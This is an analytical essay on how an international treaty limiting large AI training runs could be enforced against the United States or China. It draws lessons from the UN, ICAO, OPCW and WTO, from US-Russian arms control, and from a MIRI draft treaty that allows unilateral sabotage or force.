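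An identical penalty might also be a bad deal for China, which would suffer more from a chip embargo. The treaty could set different penalties for each country. Those against the United States might restrict purchases of AI services from the offending company and supplies of foreign memory chips, while those against China might restrict supplies of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Determining whether the two sets of penalties were equally severe would take long negotiations, which either government could abandon if its lead in AI grew.

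Even after both countries agreed, other governments would have to apply the penalties. The European Union restored its own economic restrictions on Iran after snapback, but Russia and China did not accept that the UN sanctions had been restored. In an editorial, VOA, the US government's broadcaster, accused Russia of breaching the restored resolutions by repeatedly acquiring missiles from Iran and by sending Iran attack helicopters in January 2026. The Council would need a new resolution to punish Russia for this, and Russia could veto it.

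Sanctions on the United States or China would face more resistance, because either could retaliate against countries that applied them. The accused government might also dispute the board's finding or claim that the treaty had lapsed, much as Russia and China did in 2025, which would give nervous governments an excuse to wait. Penalties that member states had already written into their own laws, outside the UN, would take effect without that delay.

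## What would enforcement against a great power need?

In the example of the over-limit training run, the accused government has five ways to escape punishment. It can keep inspectors away from the evidence, stop the agency's board from ruling against it, veto the penalty, frighten other countries out of applying it, or leave the agreement. A design that could bind the United States and China would need an answer to each:

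1. Evidence the accused cannot suppress. A government can shut inspectors out of a data centre, so the agency also needs sources beyond that government's control, such as satellite images, chip makers' sales records and whistleblowers who have gone abroad. The treaty should also treat a refusal to admit inspectors as a breach.
2. A finding the accused cannot block. The accused should have no veto and no vote in its own case, and the case should continue if it walks out.
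3. A penalty that follows without the accused's consent. Snapback achieves this by making the penalty the default.
4. States able and willing to impose the penalty. No voting rule can supply them, since each state will weigh the violator's power to retaliate.
5. A reason for the accused to stay. A government that gains nothing from the agreement can simply leave when a case begins.

The penalty must also come quickly. According to *The Closing Window*, training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but the finished model can run on just a few. Nobody yet knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone.

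Giving governments a reason to stay in the agreement is the hardest requirement to combine with the others, because the more certain an agreement is to punish a government, the less that government will want to sign it.

### Majority votes against Russia

Russia has a veto in the Security Council but not in most other international bodies, and this difference mattered in the case of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17. A missile destroyed the airliner over eastern Ukraine on July 17, 2014, killing all 298 people on board. A year later, eleven members of the Security Council voted to create a tribunal to try those responsible, but Russia vetoed the resolution.

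In March 2022 Australia and the Netherlands took their complaint to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation. Its Council of 36 states can rule on disputes by majority vote, and no party to a dispute may vote on it. Russia lost its seat on the Council in October 2022. Meduza's *U.N. aviation authority rules Russia responsible for 2014 downing* (2025) reports that Russia quit the proceedings in June 2024, saying that ICAO had no jurisdiction. The Council continued without it.

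On May 12, 2025, the ICAO Council found that Russia had broken the rule against using weapons on civil aircraft in flight. The Government of the Netherlands' *ICAO Council* (2025) describes the majority for this finding as large. According to ICAO, this was the Council's first ruling on the merits of a dispute between member states.

The penalty was very mild. According to the Dutch government's *Russia responsible for downing of Flight MH17*, the ICAO Council ordered the two sides on June 30 to begin good-faith negotiations on reparations at once. ICAO has moral influence but no regulatory power, according to an AFP report in The Moscow Times (2025). Its Assembly can suspend the voting rights of a state that defaults on a ruling, but that would matter little to a government that had already walked out.

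Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice on September 18, 2025. Under ICAO's founding treaty, such an appeal suspends the decision until the Court rules. According to the American Society of International Law, Russia argues that the treaty doesn't apply during armed conflict, and disputes the evidence and the standard of proof. It was still pursuing the case in November 2026, when Prime's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026) reported that Russia meant to expose bias among the investigators. By then the Netherlands had spent more than €220 million on the disaster and had yet to recover the money, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch government’s MH17 costs rise to €220 million as Russia delays compensation* (2026).

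MH17 was also an easier case to prove than a secret training run. The wreckage fell in Ukraine, and investigators had photographs of the missile launcher and recordings of intercepted telephone calls. Russia obstructed the investigation, as the European Court of Human Rights found in July 2025, but it could not keep all the evidence in a building on its own territory, as a state could with a training run.

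The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) also has no veto. Its Executive Council has 41 elected members, and substantive decisions need a two-thirds majority of them, or 28 votes. Russia lost its seat in November 2023 after receiving 65 of the 66 votes it needed, according to TASS's *Russia voted off OPCW Executive Council*. Poland won one of the region's three open seats with 123 votes, according to the Government of Poland's *Poland in the OPCW Executive Council* (2023).

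The Lithuanian Foreign Ministry's *For the first time, Russia fails to be elected* attributes Russia's failure to win a seat on the OPCW Executive Council to its invasion of Ukraine and its violations of the chemical weapons treaty. That is plausible, though the ballot was secret. Russia has lost every election since. It received 51 votes in 2025, according to TASS's *Russia unable to regain OPCW Executive Council seat*, and 46 in November 2026, according to UNN, a Ukrainian news agency. But losing an election is not the same as being found guilty, and Russia is still an OPCW member with a vote in the annual conference.

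Six months before it lost the seat, Russia joined Syria in blocking the final document of a review conference at the same organisation because the document mentioned Syria's use of chemical weapons (Rozei, 2023, *CWC Review Conference Fails to Achieve Consensus*). They could block it because the conference worked by consensus. When Russia and its partners forced a vote on the organisation's budget in November, the other members passed it (FDD, 2024).

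OPCW members have gone further against Syria. After Russia's vetoes ended the UN team that identified who had used chemical weapons there, members voted 82 to 24 in June 2018 to let the OPCW make those identifications itself. In April 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. Russia opposed both decisions but could not block them to protect Syria, as it had in the Security Council. Syria still had not complied when its government fell in December 2024.

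A two-thirds rule can also protect a great power that has enough allies. In November 2026, Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, reported Russia's complaint that countries with common military and political interests would hold more than a third of the council's seats. If those countries voted together, they could block a finding against the United States. An AI agency that decided by simple majority, as the IAEA's Board usually does, would be harder to block this way.

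The OPCW's best voting rule covers challenge inspections, which are short-notice searches of a suspected site that any member can demand. An inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council, or 31 members, vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. No state requested one in the treaty's first 28 years, so the rule is untested. Governments may have feared that inspectors would find nothing, or that the accused would demand an inspection in return.

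### A ruling that only the winner can stop

The World Trade Organization (WTO) came closer than either of these bodies to enforcing rules against great powers. Under the trade system that preceded it, a ruling by a panel of experts took effect only if every member accepted it, so the losing country could block it. Since 1995, a ruling has taken effect unless every member, including the country that won, votes to reject it. This rule, called reverse consensus, also applies to opening a case and authorising a penalty.

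The WTO imposes no penalties of its own. If the loser of a dispute doesn't comply with the ruling within a reasonable time, the winner may ask for permission to raise tariffs on the loser's goods or withdraw other trade benefits. The retaliation may not exceed the harm the violation is causing, and arbitrators settle any disagreement over the amount.

This worked against the United States in 2003. President George W. Bush had put tariffs of up to 30% on imported steel in March 2002. After the WTO ruled against them, the European Union prepared to retaliate against about $2.2 billion of American exports, many of them from states that Bush needed to win in the next election. He lifted the tariffs in December 2003. China also complied after losing a case to the United States, the European Union and Japan over its export quotas on rare earths, which are metals used in electronics. It dropped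 the quotas in 2015.

Small countries had less success because their retaliation hurt less. Antigua and Barbuda won a case against American restrictions on internet gambling in 2005, and arbitrators allowed it to impose retaliation worth $21 million a year. Antigua buys so little from the United States that higher tariffs would mostly have hurt its own consumers. The dispute was still unresolved twenty years later.

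The United States then found a way to stop unfavourable rulings without changing the rule on adopting them. A losing country could appeal to the Appellate Body, which had seven members on four-year terms and needed three to hear each case. Appointments required ordinary consensus, so any country could block them. American officials complained that the body was inventing obligations and interfering with US anti-dumping duties, which are tariffs on imports sold at unfairly low prices. The Obama administration blocked one member's reappointment in 2016, and from 2017 the Trump administration blocked every appointment.

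In December 2019 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body fell to one member and could no longer hear new cases, because the United States had blocked appointments. The Biden administration continued to block them. A country that loses before a panel can still appeal, and since nobody can hear the appeal, the ruling is blocked indefinitely. In September 2020 a panel ruled against American tariffs on Chinese goods, and the United States appealed the next month. The European Union, China and other members created a substitute appeals system in 2020, but it covers only countries that join, and the United States has not joined.

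An AI agency would therefore need to protect its appointments and budget as well as its findings. Board members, technical experts and the director could stay in office until successors chosen by a majority took over. Otherwise, without changing the enforcement rules, the United States or China could refuse to fill the posts of the people who apply them, much as Russia and China did with the Security Council's experts on Iran.

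Trade retaliation would also be difficult to adapt to AI. Arbitrators can estimate how much steel a tariff keeps out, but a secret training run may cause other countries no measurable loss until the model does harm. The treaty would instead need a fixed scale, with larger penalties for larger runs. WTO penalties also apply only to continuing violations, so the US was never punished for the 21 months that Bush's steel tariffs lasted, and an AI company could finish several training runs in that time.

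### Reciprocity between the United States and Russia

The United States and Russia have never given an outside body the power to rule on their nuclear treaties. Each treaty has had a joint commission like New START's, where both sides must agree. Each government watches the other with satellites and decides for itself whether the other is cheating. It can respond by withholding its own cooperation or leaving the treaty, so the penalty for a breach is that the other side may stop restraining itself.

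Detection and diplomatic pressure have sometimes been enough to make a great power comply. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar station near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which the Soviet Union was building in breach of a 1972 treaty on missile defence. The Soviet Union insisted for years that the station was for tracking objects in space. The United States kept raising the issue and made the station's removal a condition of further arms agreements. In 1989 the Soviet Union admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the station. It wanted those agreements, and it gave up fairly little because the radar had never been finished.

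Reciprocity failed to enforce the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of land-based missiles. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile. Russia denied it, and meetings of the treaty's joint commission did not settle the dispute. The United States left the treaty in August 2019, which freed it to build such missiles but did not make Russia give up the ones it had.

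New START, the last of these treaties, broke down in stages. The two sides carried out more than 300 inspections before the pandemic interrupted them in March 2020. The United States declared Russia non-compliant for refusing to resume them. After Russia suspended its participation, the United States stopped sharing data on its forces and cancelled Russian inspectors' visas. These were measured responses, but they left both countries knowing less about each other. The treaty expired in February 2026 because its terms allowed only one extension, which the two governments had already used.

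Reciprocity needs no vote and no help from other countries. In an AI agreement, however, the penalty would add to the danger. If the United States trained a forbidden model and China responded by training one as well, countries that had kept the rules would face two dangerous models. The threat would also be uneven, because the United States owns far more computing power and could do much more if the limits ended.

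A treaty can soften this by loosening the limits in steps. Britain, France and the United States agreed in 1936 to build no battleship over 35,000 tons, but included a clause letting them go higher if another country did. Japan had refused to join and would not disclose its plans, so in 1938 they raised the limit to 45,000 tons, and the treaty survived. If the United States illegally trained a large AI model, a similar clause could let China train one of the same size, but no larger. That would stop the United States from gaining a lead, but it would not make anyone safer from the models.

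### A draft that lets each side act alone

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that believes superintelligence could wipe out humanity, tried to combine several of these methods in November 2025. Its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a thousandth of the limit in the earlier example. Its institutions could almost never punish the United States or China, but each country would keep the right to act alone to stop the other.

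Under Article III, the US-Chinese Executive Council chooses the director of the technical staff, sets the budget and approves challenge inspections, all by consensus. If relations between the two countries broke down, either could block the appointment of a director, as the United States has blocked the appointment of WTO judges.

One veto in the draft would restrain the United States and China rather than protect them. Under Article IV, a training run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically at the site. Either can refuse, so an American company could not lawfully start such a run without China's permission. Deadlock would therefore prevent the training, but only if the company applied for permission in the first place.

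Under Article X, a government with credible information about a forbidden project can ask for a challenge inspection, and the accused must open the site within 24 hours of the Executive Council's approval. But approval needs consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. The drafters model this procedure on the OPCW's, but OPCW inspections go ahead unless a large majority objects.

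The article partly makes up for this by letting each power run its own investigation. The technical staff must give both governments everything they collect, unfiltered, including declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. Each government may use satellites and other intelligence, and neither may interfere with the other's. Whistleblowers and their families can get asylum. The accused government would find it hard to suppress all these sources, but the other would still have to persuade third countries with evidence it might not want to publish.

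Article XI requires the accused to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that doesn't settle the matter, the Executive Council can rule on it. The Council may then demand more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force. A ruling would presumably need consensus as well, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. The Council's recommendations could also go to the UN Security Council, where the accused would have a second veto.

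Article XII therefore contains the only penalty that neither power could block. If a government has credible evidence that anyone is developing superintelligence in breach of the agreement, it may take "Protective Actions" without the Executive Council's approval. These include cyber-sabotage, seizing chips and destroying data centres by military force. Except in emergencies, the government should first try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. It must publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and must stop once the threat is gone. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

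The definition of superintelligence makes this power broader than it first appears, because Article II presumes that any unauthorised development above the limits is aimed at superintelligence. China could therefore treat an American training run of 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations as grounds for an attack, even though DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> to train a model released in 2024. The attack would still have to be necessary and proportionate, but the attacker would be the first to judge whether it was.

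### Would Protective Actions start a war?

The drafters wrote the use of force into the agreement because they think it needs deterrence to work, and that governments are easier to deter when they know what will happen. They also argue that stating the conditions for force allows for rules against its misuse, while leaving force unmentioned would not stop anyone from using it. They hope the fast complaints procedure will persuade governments to wait for a ruling, and treat military action as a last resort.

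No treaty can stop a frightened government from attacking, though a list of steps to try beforehand might prevent a hasty decision. The promise not to retaliate is much less convincing. The country under attack would either have already broken the agreement or believe its accuser was lying. In both cases, it would be unlikely to let foreign missiles destroy its data centres without responding just because it had signed a clause. If the two countries were the United States and China, both would have nuclear weapons.

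The draft cites the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iran in June 2025 as precedents. Neither country had nuclear weapons. Both cases are also discouraging for an agreement that depends on inspection, because Iraq refused to readmit inspectors for almost four years after the bombing and Iran shut them out of the bombed sites.

An earlier treaty also gave individual countries the right to act alone, with bad results. In 1960 Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the constitution of newly independent Cyprus. If they could not agree on a joint response to a breach, each could act by itself, with the "sole aim" of restoring the arrangements in the treaty. In July 1974 Greek officers led a coup in Cyprus, and Turkey invaded five days later, citing the guarantee. The coup collapsed within days, but Turkish troops stayed and still occupy the north of the island. The MIRI draft forbids permanent occupation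 and requires attackers to stop when the threat ends, but the Cyprus treaty's limit on the purpose of intervention did not make Turkey withdraw.

The Executive Council would review each Protective Action afterwards. But if condemning one required consensus, the United States or China could block a verdict against its own attack. The veto would then protect governments that attack on weak evidence as well as those that violate the agreement.

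*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by two of the institute's leaders, deals with this problem by using majority votes. On its 15-member council, the five permanent members of the Security Council hold seats and the treaty's other members elect the remaining ten. A majority can order a challenge inspection or rule that a party has broken the treaty, so neither the United States nor China could block these decisions alone. The accused country can still reject individual inspectors, though lists approved in advance would limit the delay.

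The majority version is fairer and harder to obstruct, but it gives Washington and Beijing less reason to sign. Under the consensus version, the council could not settle a serious accusation between them, and the question would quickly become whether to attack.

### Penalties that need no vote

Chip suppliers could penalise a violator by refusing to sell to it, and they would not need approval from any international body. Like a Council embargo, this would hurt China much more than the United States.

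Governments could also threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects, an arrangement that *Superintelligence Strategy* calls "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". It would need no treaty, but each government would have to judge correctly which projects were dangerous and how much sabotage its rival would tolerate.

MIRI's drafters mention another method that they chose not to include. Each country could build switches into its chip clusters that let the other shut them down permanently. A gentler version would make chips depend on licences that several governments had to keep renewing. If a country broke or left the agreement, the others could let the licences lapse, and its chips would stop working. This comes closest to an automatic penalty. But it would also let a rival switch off hospitals' and banks' AI systems during an unrelated dispute, and both countries' armed forces would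 surely want exemptions.

### How the designs compare

The table judges each design by how well it would work against the United States or China.

| Design | Evidence | Finding | Penalty | Enforcers | Reason to stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW and ICAO, majority votes | Partly: the accused can obstruct inspectors | Yes, unless it has enough allies | Weak: loss of a seat or an order to negotiate | No: nobody has to make it pay | Yes: membership is useful and costs little |
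| WTO before December 2019 | Yes: most trade barriers are public | Yes | Yes, but slow | Partly: only large economies can hurt it | Yes: access to markets |
| WTO since December 2019 | Yes | No: it can appeal to a body with no judges | No, if it appeals | Partly | Yes |
| US-Russian reciprocity | Partly: satellites work, but inspections can stop | Each side decides for itself | Yes, but it ends the restraint | Yes: the rival | Only while both want the limits |
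| MIRI draft, consensus | Partly: it can refuse a challenge inspection | No | Yes, through action by one country | Able, but perhaps unwilling to risk war | Partly: its rival's restraint, and control of the council |
| MIRI-related draft, majority | Partly: it can reject individual inspectors | Yes | Yes, through action by one country | Able, but perhaps unwilling to risk war | Weaker: it can lose votes |

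A better design could borrow from several of these. It could use challenge inspections like the OPCW's, which would be hard to block, and a board on which the accused country had no vote could decide whether there had been a breach. The countries that supply chips, memory and cloud services could write the penalties into their own laws, to take effect as soon as the board found one. The accused would remain a member for the benefits, such as access to those supplies and the knowledge that inspectors were also watching its rival.

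The earlier example shows how much faster this would be. The company uses 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations over 100 days, so it passes the limit of 10<sup>27</sup> around day 33. Suppose inspectors notice the run on day 20, the government refuses them entry and the board rules on day 30. Suppliers stop their shipments the next day, but the company already has its chips and finishes the run.

Licensed chips could stop the run. If licences lasted a month, the last one would lapse by day 60, after the company had used about 1.8 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations. If they lasted a week, the run would end by day 37, with the company only about a tenth over the limit. But governments would have to trust one another with the power to stop most of a country's AI within a week.

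Penalties in national law are easier to imagine, and the United States has some experience with them. A 1994 American law required sanctions against any country, other than the recognized nuclear powers, that tested a nuclear weapon. When India did so in May 1998, President Bill Clinton imposed sanctions within two days, and he sanctioned Pakistan after it held its own tests later that month. But American farmers wanted to keep selling wheat to Pakistan, and in July Congress exempted food sales. That autumn it gave the president power to waive other sanctions. George W. Bush lifted most of those that remained in September 2001, when he wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, although neither country had given up its weapons.

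Automatic penalties can therefore begin on time, but they last only as long as governments are willing to accept the losses. India and Pakistan could do little to hurt the United States in return. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would be under much greater pressure if they cut off an American company. A treaty could help by sharing the losses among its members. They could agree in advance, for example, to buy the chips that a supplier could no longer sell, or to respond together if the violator imposed tariffs.

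### Would frightened leaders enforce the rules?

*The Closing Window* predicts that leaders who restrain their own AI will also enforce the limits on others, and it treats weak enforcement as one of the easier obstacles to reverse. Fear would help because it could persuade governments to accept inspections they now reject, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for nuclear weapons despite deep distrust.

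The early 1960s are a useful test of the claim. President John F. Kennedy feared a Chinese atomic bomb and was willing to restrain American testing. In July 1963, he told his envoy in Moscow, who was negotiating a partial ban on nuclear tests, to find out whether the Soviet Union would help stop China or accept American action against it. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, showed no interest. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the test ban in August, and American officials kept studying attacks on China's nuclear sites. In September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb the next month.

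China had not signed the test ban, so it was not breaking a promise, and Johnson was facing an election. AI might also frighten leaders more than one additional nuclear power did. But China can now retaliate with nuclear weapons, which it could not yet do in 1964. A government that limited its own AI would lose money and perhaps its lead, while enforcing the limits on a nuclear power might lead to war. Leaders might well accept those losses and still refuse to risk war.

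Other states would be more likely to apply penalties that do them little harm and are easy to reverse, such as refusing chip sales or letting licences lapse for a month. Even these would depend on leaders staying worried for as long as the agreement lasted, and one election changed the American position on global AI governance.
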